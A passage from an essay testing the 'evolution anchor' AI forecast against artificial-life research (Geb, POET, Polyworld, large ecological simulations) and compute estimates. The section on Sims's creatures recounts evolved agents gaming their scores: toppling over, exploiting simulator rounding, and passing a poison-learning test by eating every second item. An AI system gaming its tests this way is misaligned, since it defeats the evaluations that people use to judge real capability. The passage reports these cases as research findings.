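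Larger populations could help more where the organisms themselves create new opportunities, as Tierra's hosts did for its parasites. Testing that requires organisms that can interact in complicated ways, and simulating these takes a lot of computation. Moreno and colleagues' system DISHTINY has such organisms. Each cell runs its own evolving program and can form cooperative groups with its neighbours. Their benchmark on 64 processors had 3,600 cells per processor, or about 230,000 in all, roughly a thousandth of the number of dummy agents on the wafer-scale chip. The processors kept 92% of single-processor efficiency when they ran without waiting for one another, against 47% when they had to stay in step. Larger populations of complicated organisms therefore look technically feasible, but the runs with hundreds of millions of agents used ones that had no new abilities to evolve.

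## Measurement: tests for open-ended evolution

Tierra's programs seem to have stopped producing anything new, but observation alone can't confirm this, because a population can keep changing without producing new adaptations. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to develop statistical tests for open-ended evolution, in which a system keeps producing new adaptations without levelling off. Stricter definitions also require the most complex organisms to keep getting more complex. The recapitulation premise needs something close to this, since the route from the first nervous systems to human intelligence was long, and a population that stalls early won't complete it.

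### Counting how long genes last

The usual measure, evolutionary activity, adds up how long the components of a population persist. A component can be a gene, a whole genome or a species. Harmful genes tend to disappear, so a gene that has lasted a long time is probably useful. The computer takes snapshots of the population at regular intervals and lists the genes present in each. For gene *i* at snapshot *t*:

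- Δᵢ(*t*) is 1 if the gene is present and 0 if it is not.
- The gene's activity, *a*ᵢ(*t*), is the sum of Δᵢ over all snapshots up to *t* if the gene is present at *t*, and 0 if it is not.
- The total activity, *A*(*t*), is the sum of *a*ᵢ(*t*) over all genes.

Suppose gene A is present in five snapshots, gene B disappears after two, and gene C appears in the third and stays.

| Snapshot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
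|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Activity of B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity of C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total activity | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

At the third snapshot, the loss of B cancels the gains from A and C. After that, the total rises by two each time because both genes survive. If every gene lasted only two snapshots, and the population replaced one of its two genes each time, the total would stay at three even though every snapshot would contain a new gene.

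The total can also keep growing after evolution has stopped, as it would if A and C survived indefinitely and no other gene appeared. Researchers therefore also calculate new activity, which counts only genes that have just lasted long enough to look useful. An open-ended system needs a total that keeps growing and new activity that stays above zero.

### A copy without selection

Genes can last through luck alone. To estimate how often this happens, researchers run a shadow model, a copy of the system in which chance replaces selection. Whenever an organism in the real population reproduces or dies, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population does the same. Mutation works the same way in both.

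If the two populations run separately after starting together, the shadow soon stops resembling the real population. Channon (2006) fixed this in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* by resetting the shadow to a copy of the real population after every snapshot. A gene then gains a point if the real population still has it at the next snapshot and the shadow does not. It loses a point in the opposite case, and its score stays the same if both populations have it or neither does. In the example above, if gene A had also survived in the shadow at three of the five snapshots, its score would be two instead of five.

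A gene that makes no difference to survival is as likely to lose a point as to gain one, so its score drifts around zero. The most negative score in a run therefore shows roughly how far such a gene's score can drift by chance in either direction. If that score is −30, a gene has to reach 30 before it counts as adaptive. New activity is the sum of the scores of genes that have just crossed this threshold, divided by the number of genes present.

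### Fossils pass, Evita and Bugs fail

*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used activity statistics to sort evolving systems into three classes. Systems in class 1 produce no adaptive activity. In class 2, new adaptations keep appearing, but activity is bounded. In class 3, they also keep appearing, and total activity grows without limit because the number of components rises, the average component keeps getting older, or both.

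The fossil record belongs to class 3. In a paper published a year earlier, Bedau, Packard and others found a strong upward trend in the fossils but none in two artificial worlds. One was Evita, in which strings of code copy themselves much as in Tierra, and the other was Bugs, in which simple agents live on a grid. In 1998, Bedau and colleagues found that Echo, a model ecology by the computer scientist John Holland, also lacked the unbounded growth seen in the fossils.

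The fossil record was held to an easier test than the artificial systems because nobody can run a shadow model of the Earth. Bedau and colleagues argued that a family of organisms must have been fairly successful to leave fossils at all, so the record already filters out luck. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than the measured comparison with a shadow model that the artificial systems had to pass. The fossil data also track whole families of species, which are much larger units than the genomes of digital organisms.

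Stout and Spector (2005) tested the classification by trying to get a class 3 result from systems that nobody would call lifelike. They tried populations that changed only by chance, populations with a fixed fitness function, and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals. None reached class 3, and Stout and Spector credited much of this to Channon's way of scoring each gene against the shadow.

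Stout and Spector also noticed that a population with a fixed goal runs out of useful innovations, but if the goal keeps changing, old innovations lose their value and activity stops accumulating. To reach class 3, a system must always require new adaptations while keeping the old ones useful, which they called "a tall order". This trade-off complicates the proposal that an engineer could breed intelligence with a graded series of tests, because each new test would have to preserve what the population had learned from the earlier ones.

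### How Geb works

Channon (2024) reports in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* that by 2024 only one self-contained artificial system had passed the stricter version of the test. That system was Geb, which Channon designed. "Self-contained" excludes systems that draw on continuing human activity, such as the global economy.

Geb's world is a 20-by-20 grid with edges that wrap around and at most one agent per square. An agent can move forward, turn left or right, mate with the agent in front of it, or kill that agent. Each agent's small neural network chooses between these actions, and its inputs come from the outputs of nearby agents' networks. Geb has no fitness function. Only agents that mate before another agent kills them leave offspring.

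Every run starts with agents whose entire genome is a single 0. Crossover cuts the two parents' genomes one position apart, so genomes can grow longer. Once a genome is long enough, stretches of it act as rules for building the agent's neural network. Each rule applies to neurons with a certain label and can replace one neuron with two, wired together as the rule specifies. Channon treats these rules as genes and counts only those that help build an agent's network.

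In all the early runs, the first dominant species turned in circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. The agents' networks stimulated one another, which kept the whole group spinning, and an attacker could reach them only with very good timing. Then "rebels" appeared, whose networks responded to the signals the spinners sent one another. A rebel could turn to face a spinner and keep facing that way while trying to kill and reproduce. More species seem to have followed, but their networks are too tangled for anyone to work out what they do.

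Channon tested Geb in two sets of 20 runs. One typical run lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million births. In the set that used the stricter test, three runs effectively died out and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. The other fifteen were typically class 3, with new activity staying positive and the median gene continuing to accumulate activity. Channon blames the failures on the small population, which never exceeds 400 agents.

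A likely reason for Geb's success is that each agent's environment consists of other agents, which are also evolving. A new way of fighting creates a need for a new defence, while basic abilities such as turning and mating remain useful. Geb may therefore meet Stout and Spector's two conditions. But many systems have evolving competitors, and the results do not show which of Geb's features explain its success.

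Channon designed both Geb and the stricter test, so an independent replication would be valuable. Nobody can watch the later innovations happen, so the evidence for them is almost entirely statistical. In these runs the number of different genes had an upper limit, so total activity grew because useful genes got older, not because agents contained more of them. Geb passed a test of continuing adaptation, but this doesn't show that anything became more complex.

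Few other systems have come close. Channon credits Pichler's computational ecosystem with unbounded total activity before correction for luck. Genelife is a variant of Conway's Game of Life in which every live cell carries a genome. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports that new activity stayed positive in several versions of Genelife, which is only part of the stricter test.

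### From ten genes to sixteen

The size of Geb's world might have caused the ceiling on its genes. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) therefore varied the length of the grid from 10 to 80 squares and the maximum number of neurons per agent from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination. Some runs took years and included billions of births. Channon measured complexity as the number of different active genes in the most complex agent, averaged over time steps two million to three million.

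Enlarging the world alone raised complexity only up to a limit, and so did allowing more neurons. When both increased together, complexity kept rising throughout the range tested, but only with the logarithm of the scale. If the scale is 1 for a world 10 squares long with 20 neurons per agent, the fitted line is:

active genes = 10.17 + 1.87 × log2(scale)

Each time both the world's length and the neuron limit double, the line rises by fewer than two genes. It goes from about ten genes at the smallest size to about sixteen at the largest, which has 64 times as many squares.

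Channon then extrapolated the line to a world 80 million squares long, with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents and 160 million neurons in each. The scale is 8 million, and log2(8,000,000) is about 22.9, so the line gives 10.17 + 1.87 × 22.9, or about 53 active genes. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Matching it would require a log2(scale) of about 10,700, which means a scale of about 10^3223 and a population of about 10^6449, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

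### How far can the line stretch?

That result comes from one system tested at four sizes, the largest only eight times as long as the smallest, so it is not enough to rule out repeating evolution by making the population bigger. Over such a short range, a logarithm is hard to distinguish from other slow-growing curves. The last column of the table below shows a power law, number of genes = 10.17 × scale^0.211, that matches Channon's line at the smallest and largest sizes tested.

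| World length | Maximum population | Genes, logarithm | Genes, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| 80 | 6,400 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| 80 million | 6.4 × 10^15 | 53 | 290 |
| 2.2 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^30 | 99 | 11,000 |

The logarithmic and power-law curves differ by less than 0.3 genes at the two middle population sizes, about the sampling error of an average over 20 runs. But under the power law, a population of about 10^33 would be enough for 20,000 genes. That is still far out of reach, though it is 6,400 orders of magnitude smaller than the population the logarithm implies.

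The gene counts of real organisms are another reason to doubt the logarithm. Channon notes that the Earth has far more than 6.4 quadrillion microbes, so Geb's scaling need not conflict with the history of life. But the last row of the table has about as many agents as the Earth has microbes, and the logarithm predicts only 99 genes there, far fewer than a nematode has.

The power law may still be wrong. Geb's genes are rules for wiring a network, so they don't correspond one to one with genes that code for proteins. Both curves also assume that the neuron limit grows with the world, which would give each agent in the last row quadrillions of neurons, whereas *C. elegans* has 302. Larger worlds may also need more time to reach their maximum, and if so, averaging over the same million time steps understates it.

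Life may have escaped a curve like Geb's by changing how it evolved. Channon thinks the most promising approach is to find out what allows evolution to produce major transitions, such as the change from single cells to bodies. Each transition produced new kinds of parts for selection to act on. Channon also thinks that simulating the whole sequence is infeasible, and that programmers will therefore have to build in some of the results. This would save an enormous amount of computation, but selection would not have produced those results by itself.

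### Twenty runs of ToLSim

*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (De Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) applied the stricter test to another system, ToLSim (Tree of Life Simulation), which Sinapayen had written to study how species form. A region in the middle of a 50-by-50 grid of cells constantly produces random agents. Most die without reproducing, but within a few hundred time steps some begin to clone themselves, and evolution starts. Agents live by eating one another. A predator must have a sensor that matches one of its prey's traits, such as speed, and more energy than the prey.

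De Pinho and Sinapayen ran ToLSim 20 times for two million steps each. Before any correction for luck, total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, which would have made them look open-ended. It levelled off in four runs and was unclear in the other eight. To correct for luck, they compared each run with a shadow model in which selection was random, and no run passed. New activity was almost always zero, and the corrected totals drifted below zero, probably because random selection preserved a greater variety of genes than real selection did.

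The failure makes sense because ToLSim's agents can change so little. They inherit a short list of numbers, such as speed, lifespan and energy per child, plus a set of sensors. Evolution can adjust the numbers, but it can't add a new kind of trait the way it can add a new rule in Geb. De Pinho and Sinapayen also suggest that ToLSim might do better with other settings, or that the test might succeed if it tracked individuals or species instead of genes.

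Their definition of a gene may matter too. They counted each value of a trait as a gene, so a speed of 3 and a speed of 4 were different genes, and they left out the sensors, where an arms race between predators and prey would be most likely to appear. They also judged by eye whether each curve was levelling off. More systematic methods exist, but no finite run can prove that a curve has no ceiling.

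### Novelty, size and complexity can come apart

López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, object to activity statistics because the researcher must choose the components in advance, and the choice is arbitrary. The statistics also treat a gene that acquires a new function as the same gene. Several groups have therefore looked for other measures.

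*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) measures change, novelty, diversity and complexity separately. It excludes any organism whose lineage dies out within a set number of generations, instead of running a shadow model. This filter is much easier to apply to a new system, but Channon objects that a lineage can survive by luck, which a shadow model corrects for. López-Díaz and colleagues add that some of the MODES measures make sense only in Avida.

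Measuring novelty and complexity separately is wise. Hash Chemistry is a family of models in which a hash function assigns a fixed but essentially arbitrary score to any group of particles or cells, and groups with higher scores tend to replace the others. In one version, patterns of coloured cells compete on a grid, and the winner of each contest copies itself over the loser. In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) ran this version for 20,000 steps on grids of different sizes. On grids up to about 300 cells long, typical patterns stayed at two or three cells, yet the number of different patterns kept rising with no sign of levelling off. The system would therefore have looked open-ended to a researcher who counted only novelty and stalled to one who measured only size.

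None of ten runs showed runaway growth on a grid of length 300, but five of ten did at length 320, where a single structure could spread over about 65% of the grid. Horiguchi and Sayama traced this to two causes. The program chooses competitors by picking cells at random, so large patterns compete more often and leave more copies, but the edges of a small grid cut growing patterns off before they can take over. When the researchers removed the edges by wrapping the grid around, 29 of 30 runs showed runaway growth, even on small grids.

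This supports the suspicion that small experiments can miss what happens in large ones, since a 14% increase in area was enough to change the outcome. A rising curve also may not mean greater ability. The giant structures grew in size by a factor of thousands without any sign that they could do more. They won by occupying space, and success no longer went along with a high score.

Other researchers use AI models to judge novelty. ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life) uses a vision-language model, which converts images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the parameters of a simulated world until its images match a description, such as "a caterpillar". In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) added a second model that takes the resulting images and generates the next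 description. They score each frame's novelty as one minus its similarity to the most similar earlier frame, so an exact repeat scores zero.

The experiment used nine starting descriptions, with eight rounds each. When each round aimed only at the latest description, the score rose by an average of 0.009 between the first round and the last, with an uncertainty of 0.004. When each round had to match the whole sequence of descriptions, the rise was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. In one of these runs, which started from "a flower", the second model repeated the word "fragment" in its last four proposals. The score also measures only whether a picture looks different, so nothing in the picture has to survive, reproduce or do anything useful.

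*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a richer world, in which 20 agents driven by a language model look for food on a grid, reproduce, and die within 100 time steps. They can leave written notes that other agents can read, edit and build on after the writer dies. Runs lasted up to 3,000 steps, with five runs for each of eight sets of conditions. A second language model scored the novelty of each note from 0 to 5 and traced which earlier notes had influenced it.

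Most notes scored zero for novelty. Under the main conditions, only about 0.4% reached medium or high novelty, but the longest chains of influence averaged 175 steps. For example, later agents extended earlier agents' plans for sharing energy. When agents could not read existing notes, the chains were much shorter and the notes were simpler. The novelty scores need careful interpretation because each note is compared only with earlier ones. "Hello, I'm alive!", one of the first notes, scored 5.

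TerraLingua is good evidence that a population can accumulate culture, but it shows little about what selection can produce. Offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits, but the language model that controls the agents never changes. The model's abilities came from training on human writing before the experiment began, so a forecaster can't attribute them to the few thousand steps of evolution that followed.

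### What the tests mean for forecasts

A population that reached human-level intelligence and then never changed again would fail a test of open-endedness, but it would still satisfy someone trying to evolve a mind. Failure counts against the recapitulation premise when the organisms are still simple, as in Evita, Bugs and ToLSim. In that case, running the same world for longer is unlikely to help much. Somebody has to design a better one, and a forecast that extrapolates the price of computation can't predict when that will happen.

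Passing a test for open-ended evolution shows that further evolution has kept yielding some return, but not that the return is large enough to be useful. Geb passed with agents that had about a dozen active genes. On Channon's line, each additional gene requires roughly twice the population. For the forecasts to hold, artificial selection must get about 100,000 times as much from each FLOP as nature did. On Channon's line, a population 100,000 times larger gains about 16 genes.

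We can also estimate how far Geb could be scaled up with all the compute in the evolution anchor. Channon's two original sets of runs together took about three years on a processor running at a billion cycles a second, or roughly 2 × 10^15 cycles per run. If one cycle counts as one FLOP, and the compute required is proportional to the number of agents times the number of neurons in each, then 10^41 FLOP would allow a scale of about 5 × 10^8. The logarithm predicts about 64 active genes at that scale, and the power law about 700. This elevenfold gap comes entirely from the choice between two curves that fit the existing data about equally well, and we couldn't infer from either number whether the agents could think.

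A larger experiment could distinguish between these curves. In a world 640 squares long, with up to 1,280 neurons per agent, the logarithm predicts 21 genes and the power law 24, a difference that 20 runs should easily detect. Each run would need about 500 times as much computation as Channon's largest, so it would probably require parallel hardware. But that is still tiny compared with the evolution anchor, and forecasters would learn more about the return on artificial selection from this experiment than from a better count of nematodes.

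## Simulated worlds: evolving bodies, brains and behaviour

The evolution anchor counts the computation that nervous systems performed, so the closest computer experiments are those in which selection acts on a brain that senses its surroundings and moves a body. Geb's agents have such brains but can perform only a few simple actions. Other researchers have evolved swimmers, walkers, and foragers that can see.

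### Bodies made of blocks

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims, then at the computer company Thinking Machines, evolved bodies and brains together. Each creature was made of connected blocks and lived in a simulated world with its own physics. A small neural network took in signals from the limbs and set the force at each joint. Sims selected for swimming, walking and jumping in separate runs. According to the notes for *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a video of the results, each population had several hundred creatures, simulated on a supercomputer.

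The genome was a set of building instructions. In a companion paper, *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, Sims explains that the instructions can define a part once, including its local nerves, and then repeat it. A single mutation can therefore change every leg or add another leg complete with nerves.

Taylor and Massey report in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that by 2001 several researchers had reproduced Sims's results on ordinary PCs, and in some cases extended them. Computers have improved enormously since then, but Lehman, Clune and colleagues still counted Sims's creatures among the field's most iconic products in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The creatures' lasting fame is only weak evidence, since fame isn't a measure of progress, but it doesn't suggest that faster hardware alone transformed what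 people could evolve.

### Falling over instead of walking

As Lehman and colleagues recount, Sims scored his creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and selection at first favoured tall, rigid bodies that toppled over instead of walking. Some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims stopped this by letting each creature collapse before scoring began. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the simulator's rounding of their motion gave them extra energy.

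Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some grew into towers instead. Krcah then scored them by how high their lowest block rose, which produced a long pole with a heavy head. It fell head first and swung its foot into the air, which raised its score almost tenfold without any jumping.

Another case from the collection is more directly relevant to intelligence. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn which foods were poisonous. They changed the poisonous items at random every generation, so no network could inherit the answer. The best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. The researchers had alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by eating every second item. Presenting the items in random order solved the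 problem.

Shulman and Bostrom suggested that an engineer could save computation by selecting for intelligence alone, and Cotra thought an engineer could design cleaner tests of ability than survival in the wild. Ellefsen and colleagues had designed such a test for one ingredient of intelligence, but networks passed it by eating every second item, without learning anything about food. An animal that did this in a real forest would soon die, because safe and poisonous mushrooms don't alternate there.

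Lehman and colleagues picked these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such things happen. The problems were also usually simple to fix once somebody had noticed and understood them. It's easy to see that a tower is falling rather than walking, but it could be very hard to tell whether a network is reasoning or has picked up a pattern in the questions. Varying the tests makes such patterns rarer but takes more computation, and the saving shrinks as the tests approach the variety of the natural world.

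### Polyworld: selection against drift

Polyworld, which Larry Yaeger introduced in 1994, also avoids a misleading score, because it needs no fitness function as long as its agents mate often enough to sustain the population. The agents share a bounded plane that contains food. Their seven actions are moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking, lighting up and focusing their vision. *Ideal Free Distribution in Agents with Evolved Neural Architectures* (2011) describes agents with roughly 50 to 200 neurons, whose connections change with experience during the agent's life. Every action uses energy, and so does neural activity.

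Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, asked whether selection makes these brains more complex, or whether complexity just drifts upwards because the first brains are so simple. They measured complexity as

*C* = *H*(whole network) − the sum over all neurons of *H*(neuron, given the others)

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. Take three neurons that are each on half the time. If they are independent, *C* is 3 − 3 = 0. If they always do the same thing, *C* is 1 − 0 = 1. If the third is on exactly when the first two differ, *C* is 2 − 0 = 2. The measure is therefore highest when neurons do different things but still depend on one another.

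Yaeger and colleagues ran ten simulations of 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. They repeated each one as a shadow model, with chance in place of selection.

For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it. The founders could not sustain their numbers, so their descendants had to improve or die out. Complexity under selection then levelled off. The drifting populations overtook the selected ones by about step 7,000 and stayed ahead, finishing at around 0.33 against 0.275 for the selected populations. Yaeger and colleagues think that selection had produced a brain that was "good enough", after which most changes were harmful. Complexity rose again in three of the ten selected populations after step 20,000, apparently because a better behaviour had spread.

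This result makes it unlikely that the plateau occurred because mutation couldn't produce more complex brains, since they appeared readily under drift. Selection removed them because they brought no advantage in that world. Greater complexity also doesn't guarantee greater ability. When Yaeger and colleagues selected directly for *C*, it rose to about 0.9, but the agents spun in circles.

### How POET builds its own obstacle courses

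If better brains no longer bring an advantage in a simulated world, one remedy is to let the world evolve too. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) did this with obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker's neural network has 24 inputs and about 2,800 parameters. The walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, and a course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

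POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. It then repeats three steps, though the first and third only at intervals:

1. It creates new courses by randomly changing old ones, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump. Only a course whose walker scores at least 200 can have offspring. POET discards a new course if a walker scores below 50 on it, which makes it too hard, or above 300, which makes it too easy. It gives priority to the courses least like earlier ones.
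2. It trains each walker on its own course using evolution strategies, a method that tries 512 random variations of the network's parameters and moves the parameters towards the variations that scored best.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The population holds 20 courses in the main experiments, and the oldest drop out to make room.

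One family of walkers shows why the transfers matter. On flat ground, a walker learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then copied this walker back to the flat course, where further training raised its score to 349. The original walker, given the same amount of training without the transfer, reached only 309.

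### What direct training could not do

Wang and colleagues then used the same evolution strategies to train new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had already solved, with five attempts per course. The best scores were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers had learned to go as far as the first serious obstacle and stop, which avoided the penalty for falling.

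Wang and colleagues got better results when they started walkers on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target, using as much training as POET had needed. This often worked on the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed on the other two. When they ran POET without transfers, it solved no courses at the hardest level.

With equal computation, how well the walkers did depended heavily on the order in which they faced problems. The Avida experiments with EQU had a similar result, but the experimenters had to choose the intermediate rewards. POET generated its own intermediate steps, including some that a person would probably not have planned. People still chose the types of obstacle, the scoring rule and the walker's body.

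The comparison favours POET in one respect, because POET had already solved every test course. It might also fail on some other course, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee a solution to a problem chosen in advance, as intelligence is when a forecaster expects evolution to produce it.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) repeated the test in *Enhanced POET* with fifteen courses from the early, middle and late parts of five new runs. They also tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. Neither method solved any of the late courses, whether it trained on them directly or on a series of gradually steeper versions.

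### Counting new problems solved

The original POET described a course with a few numbers, such as the height of its stumps, so it could only produce more of the same kinds of obstacle. In Enhanced POET, a small neural network generates the terrain, and mutations can add neurons and connections to that network, so the terrain can become more intricate without a fixed limit. Enhanced POET also has a more general test of novelty, which counts a course as new if the walkers rank in an unfamiliar order on it.

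To compare the two versions, Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that each created and solved. A course counted only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced up to then, and a walker later solved it. The original version's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to learn.

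This is one of the clearest cases of researchers removing a plateau by changing what could evolve. But when Wang and colleagues tried each walker on the first 80 courses of a run, they found that the walkers were specialists and often failed even on courses older than their own. The rising count therefore does not mean that any walker was becoming more capable in general. Wang and colleagues expect the count to level off eventually, when there are no new courses that a two-legged walker could physically cross.

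### Sixty thousand agents without a reward

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) returned to a much larger world without scores in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their agents live on grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares and need water, energy and biomass, the material for building offspring. They can rest, move, eat, attack and reproduce. Each has a neural network with about 10,000 to 25,000 parameters and no memory, so its choices depend only on what it senses at that moment. A child gets a copy of its parent's network with small random changes to the weights, and networks change in no other way.

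One set of experiments simulated a beach. Early on, agents wandered out of the sea, failed to find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. The sea gradually ran short of biomass, and whole populations starved. Any agent that could walk inland, eat and return to the water would have had plenty of food.

Agents rarely evolved these trips without a compass. Bejjani and colleagues call the trips "mining" and detect them by a fall of at least 10% in the biomass lying on land. With a compass, agents evolved mining in all four runs on each of the three largest grids, in three of four runs on a grid of length 128, and in two of four on a grid of length 64. Without one, they evolved it in only one of twenty runs, on the largest grid, and sixteen of the twenty populations died out.

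Agents evolved mining more reliably in larger worlds. To check that this was not just an effect of averaging, Bejjani and colleagues divided the same total area into 4 worlds of length 512, 16 of length 256, or 64 of length 128. Agents with compasses evolved mining in all 4 of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but only unreliably in the smallest, many of which lost their whole population. The researchers conclude that scale changes the ecology, perhaps by preserving more diversity.

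A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that a larger world gives evolution more chances to discover mining. A world of length 512 has the area of sixteen worlds of length 128, and a useful mutation in one corner can spread to the rest. If each small world had a 50% chance of discovering mining, there would be a 99.998% chance that at least one of sixteen would do so. A single large world would therefore make the discovery almost certain, even if its agents were no cleverer.

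The experiments on vision suggest the same. In an ocean world, some agents could see a seven-by-seven patch of squares around them, while others were blind. The table gives averages over four runs.

| Grid length | Sighted agents | Blind agents | Sighted per 100 squares | Blind per 100 squares | Kills per attack, sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 0.78 |
| 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 0.76 |
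| 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 0.73 |

Sighted agents moved less, ate more and aimed their attacks better than blind agents. On the largest grid, their attacks were about three times as likely to kill. The ratio of sighted to blind agents also rose with the size of the world, from 1.3 to 2.8.

But the sighted agents' growing advantage came entirely from the blind agents doing worse. Many blind agents gathered in the corners, which make up a smaller share of a larger world. As the grid grew, the sighted agents' population density fell slightly and their attacks became slightly less deadly. By these measures, selection did not produce better foragers or hunters in a world with 64 times the area and nearly 60 times the population.

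### A billionth of a second of evolution

We estimate that the agents' brains used roughly 10^16 FLOP in the largest of these runs. A network with 22,500 parameters needs about two FLOP per parameter, or 45,000 FLOP, to choose an action. About 63,000 agents acted at each step, and the largest sighted runs ended at 1.7 million steps because processor time was limited. That makes 1.1 × 10^11 choices and about 5 × 10^15 FLOP. A full two million steps with the simulator's maximum of 131,072 agents would take 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP.

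Enhanced POET used about the same amount of compute. It ran for 60,000 rounds with up to 40 courses, 512 trials per course and 2,000 time steps per trial, and its small network needs about 5,400 FLOP per step. The total is at most 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, excluding the transfers.

The evolution anchor is 10^41, which is 25 orders of magnitude more than either experiment used. On Cotra's figures, either experiment amounts to about a billionth of a second of evolution, or about as much computation as a million nematodes perform in their lifetimes. Bejjani and colleagues' grids differ in area by a factor of 256, so their comparison of scales covers 2.4 orders of magnitude, compared with the 25 between the experiments and the anchor.

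These totals leave out the compute needed to simulate the world, an amount that is also disputed for the anchor. A run of two million steps on the largest beach took about 10 hours on one H100, an AI processor, and the largest sighted runs took about 12. At its peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 could perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP in 12 hours, so even with the simulated world included, the runs are still 21 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

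Much larger experiments are feasible, since training GPT-4 took about two billion times as much computation as the agents' brains used. John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* that Bejjani's group is working to spread its worlds over several processors. A thousand H100s running for a hundred days could do about 200,000 times as much computation as one run does now, which would cover five of the 25 orders of magnitude.

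These experiments amount to a billionth of a second of evolution, so defenders of the evolution anchor can fairly say that nobody should expect them to produce a mind. But that difference in scale also makes it impossible to extrapolate from the experiments' successes, because nobody knows whether more computation would keep producing gains at the same rate over the next 25 orders of magnitude.

### Computation, worlds or genes?

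Researchers can attribute stalled progress to too little computation, too simple a world, or a genetic code that can't express anything better. The evolution anchor fits the first explanation best because, of the three, it measures only computation.

Some results do suggest that more computation would help. Three Polyworld populations improved late in their runs, so others might have done so with more time. Population size also affected which brains could evolve. Bejjani and colleagues tried networks with three layers instead of two on the beach. Half of these populations died out on a grid of length 256, but they consistently survived and mined on one of length 512. A larger brain has more parameters, so evolution may need a larger population to find good values for them.

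The plateaus fit the other explanations better. The original POET stopped finding new problems a third of the way through the comparison, with plenty of computation left. Polyworld's selected populations settled on simple brains even though mutation could produce more complex ones. *Artificial Life, Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that the weak point was the simulated worlds, which were too simple to keep rewarding the clever moves that mutation and selection kept finding.

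Enhanced POET supports this view, but its results don't separate the effect of a richer world from that of a better genetic encoding. Wang and colleagues made the terrain richer by giving the courses a genetic encoding that mutations could extend. They also changed the novelty test and the transfer rule, so a comparison with the original POET doesn't isolate the effect of the terrain, although they attribute the original's plateau to its encoding.

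If the agents' genetic code allowed only a narrow range of designs, a richer world would not remove that limit. Sims's creatures could evolve extra limbs, and Polyworld's genes can change the layout of a brain. In Bejjani and colleagues' main runs, mutation can only adjust the weights of a network whose size and wiring are fixed. The team left out memory to keep the networks small, which may already limit what information the agents can use. Widening the agents' view from seven squares to nine made almost no difference to the population, perhaps because an agent without memory gains little from seeing distant objects.

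Aaron Walsman, who led the study, asks in John's article whether evolving a virtual octopus would take a huge world or a small, well-designed one. Moravec's octopus had to remember the corked fishbowl while it was back in its lair, and no mutation can give these agents a memory. Even running these agents for 10^41 FLOP would not produce that octopus, so at least for this system, somebody has to change the genetic code before more computation can help.

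## Optimisation: evolutionary algorithms compared with gradient descent

Engineers who use evolutionary algorithms have an easier job than people who build artificial worlds, because they can choose a genetic code that suits the task and usually know how to score the result. They can also compare their algorithms with gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern AI, and some have recorded how their results improved with more computing power.

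### Five powers of ten in genetic programming

In genetic programming, the candidates are programs, or instructions for building something such as a circuit. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that meet at least one of eight standards for matching human work, such as equalling a patented invention or competing successfully against people.

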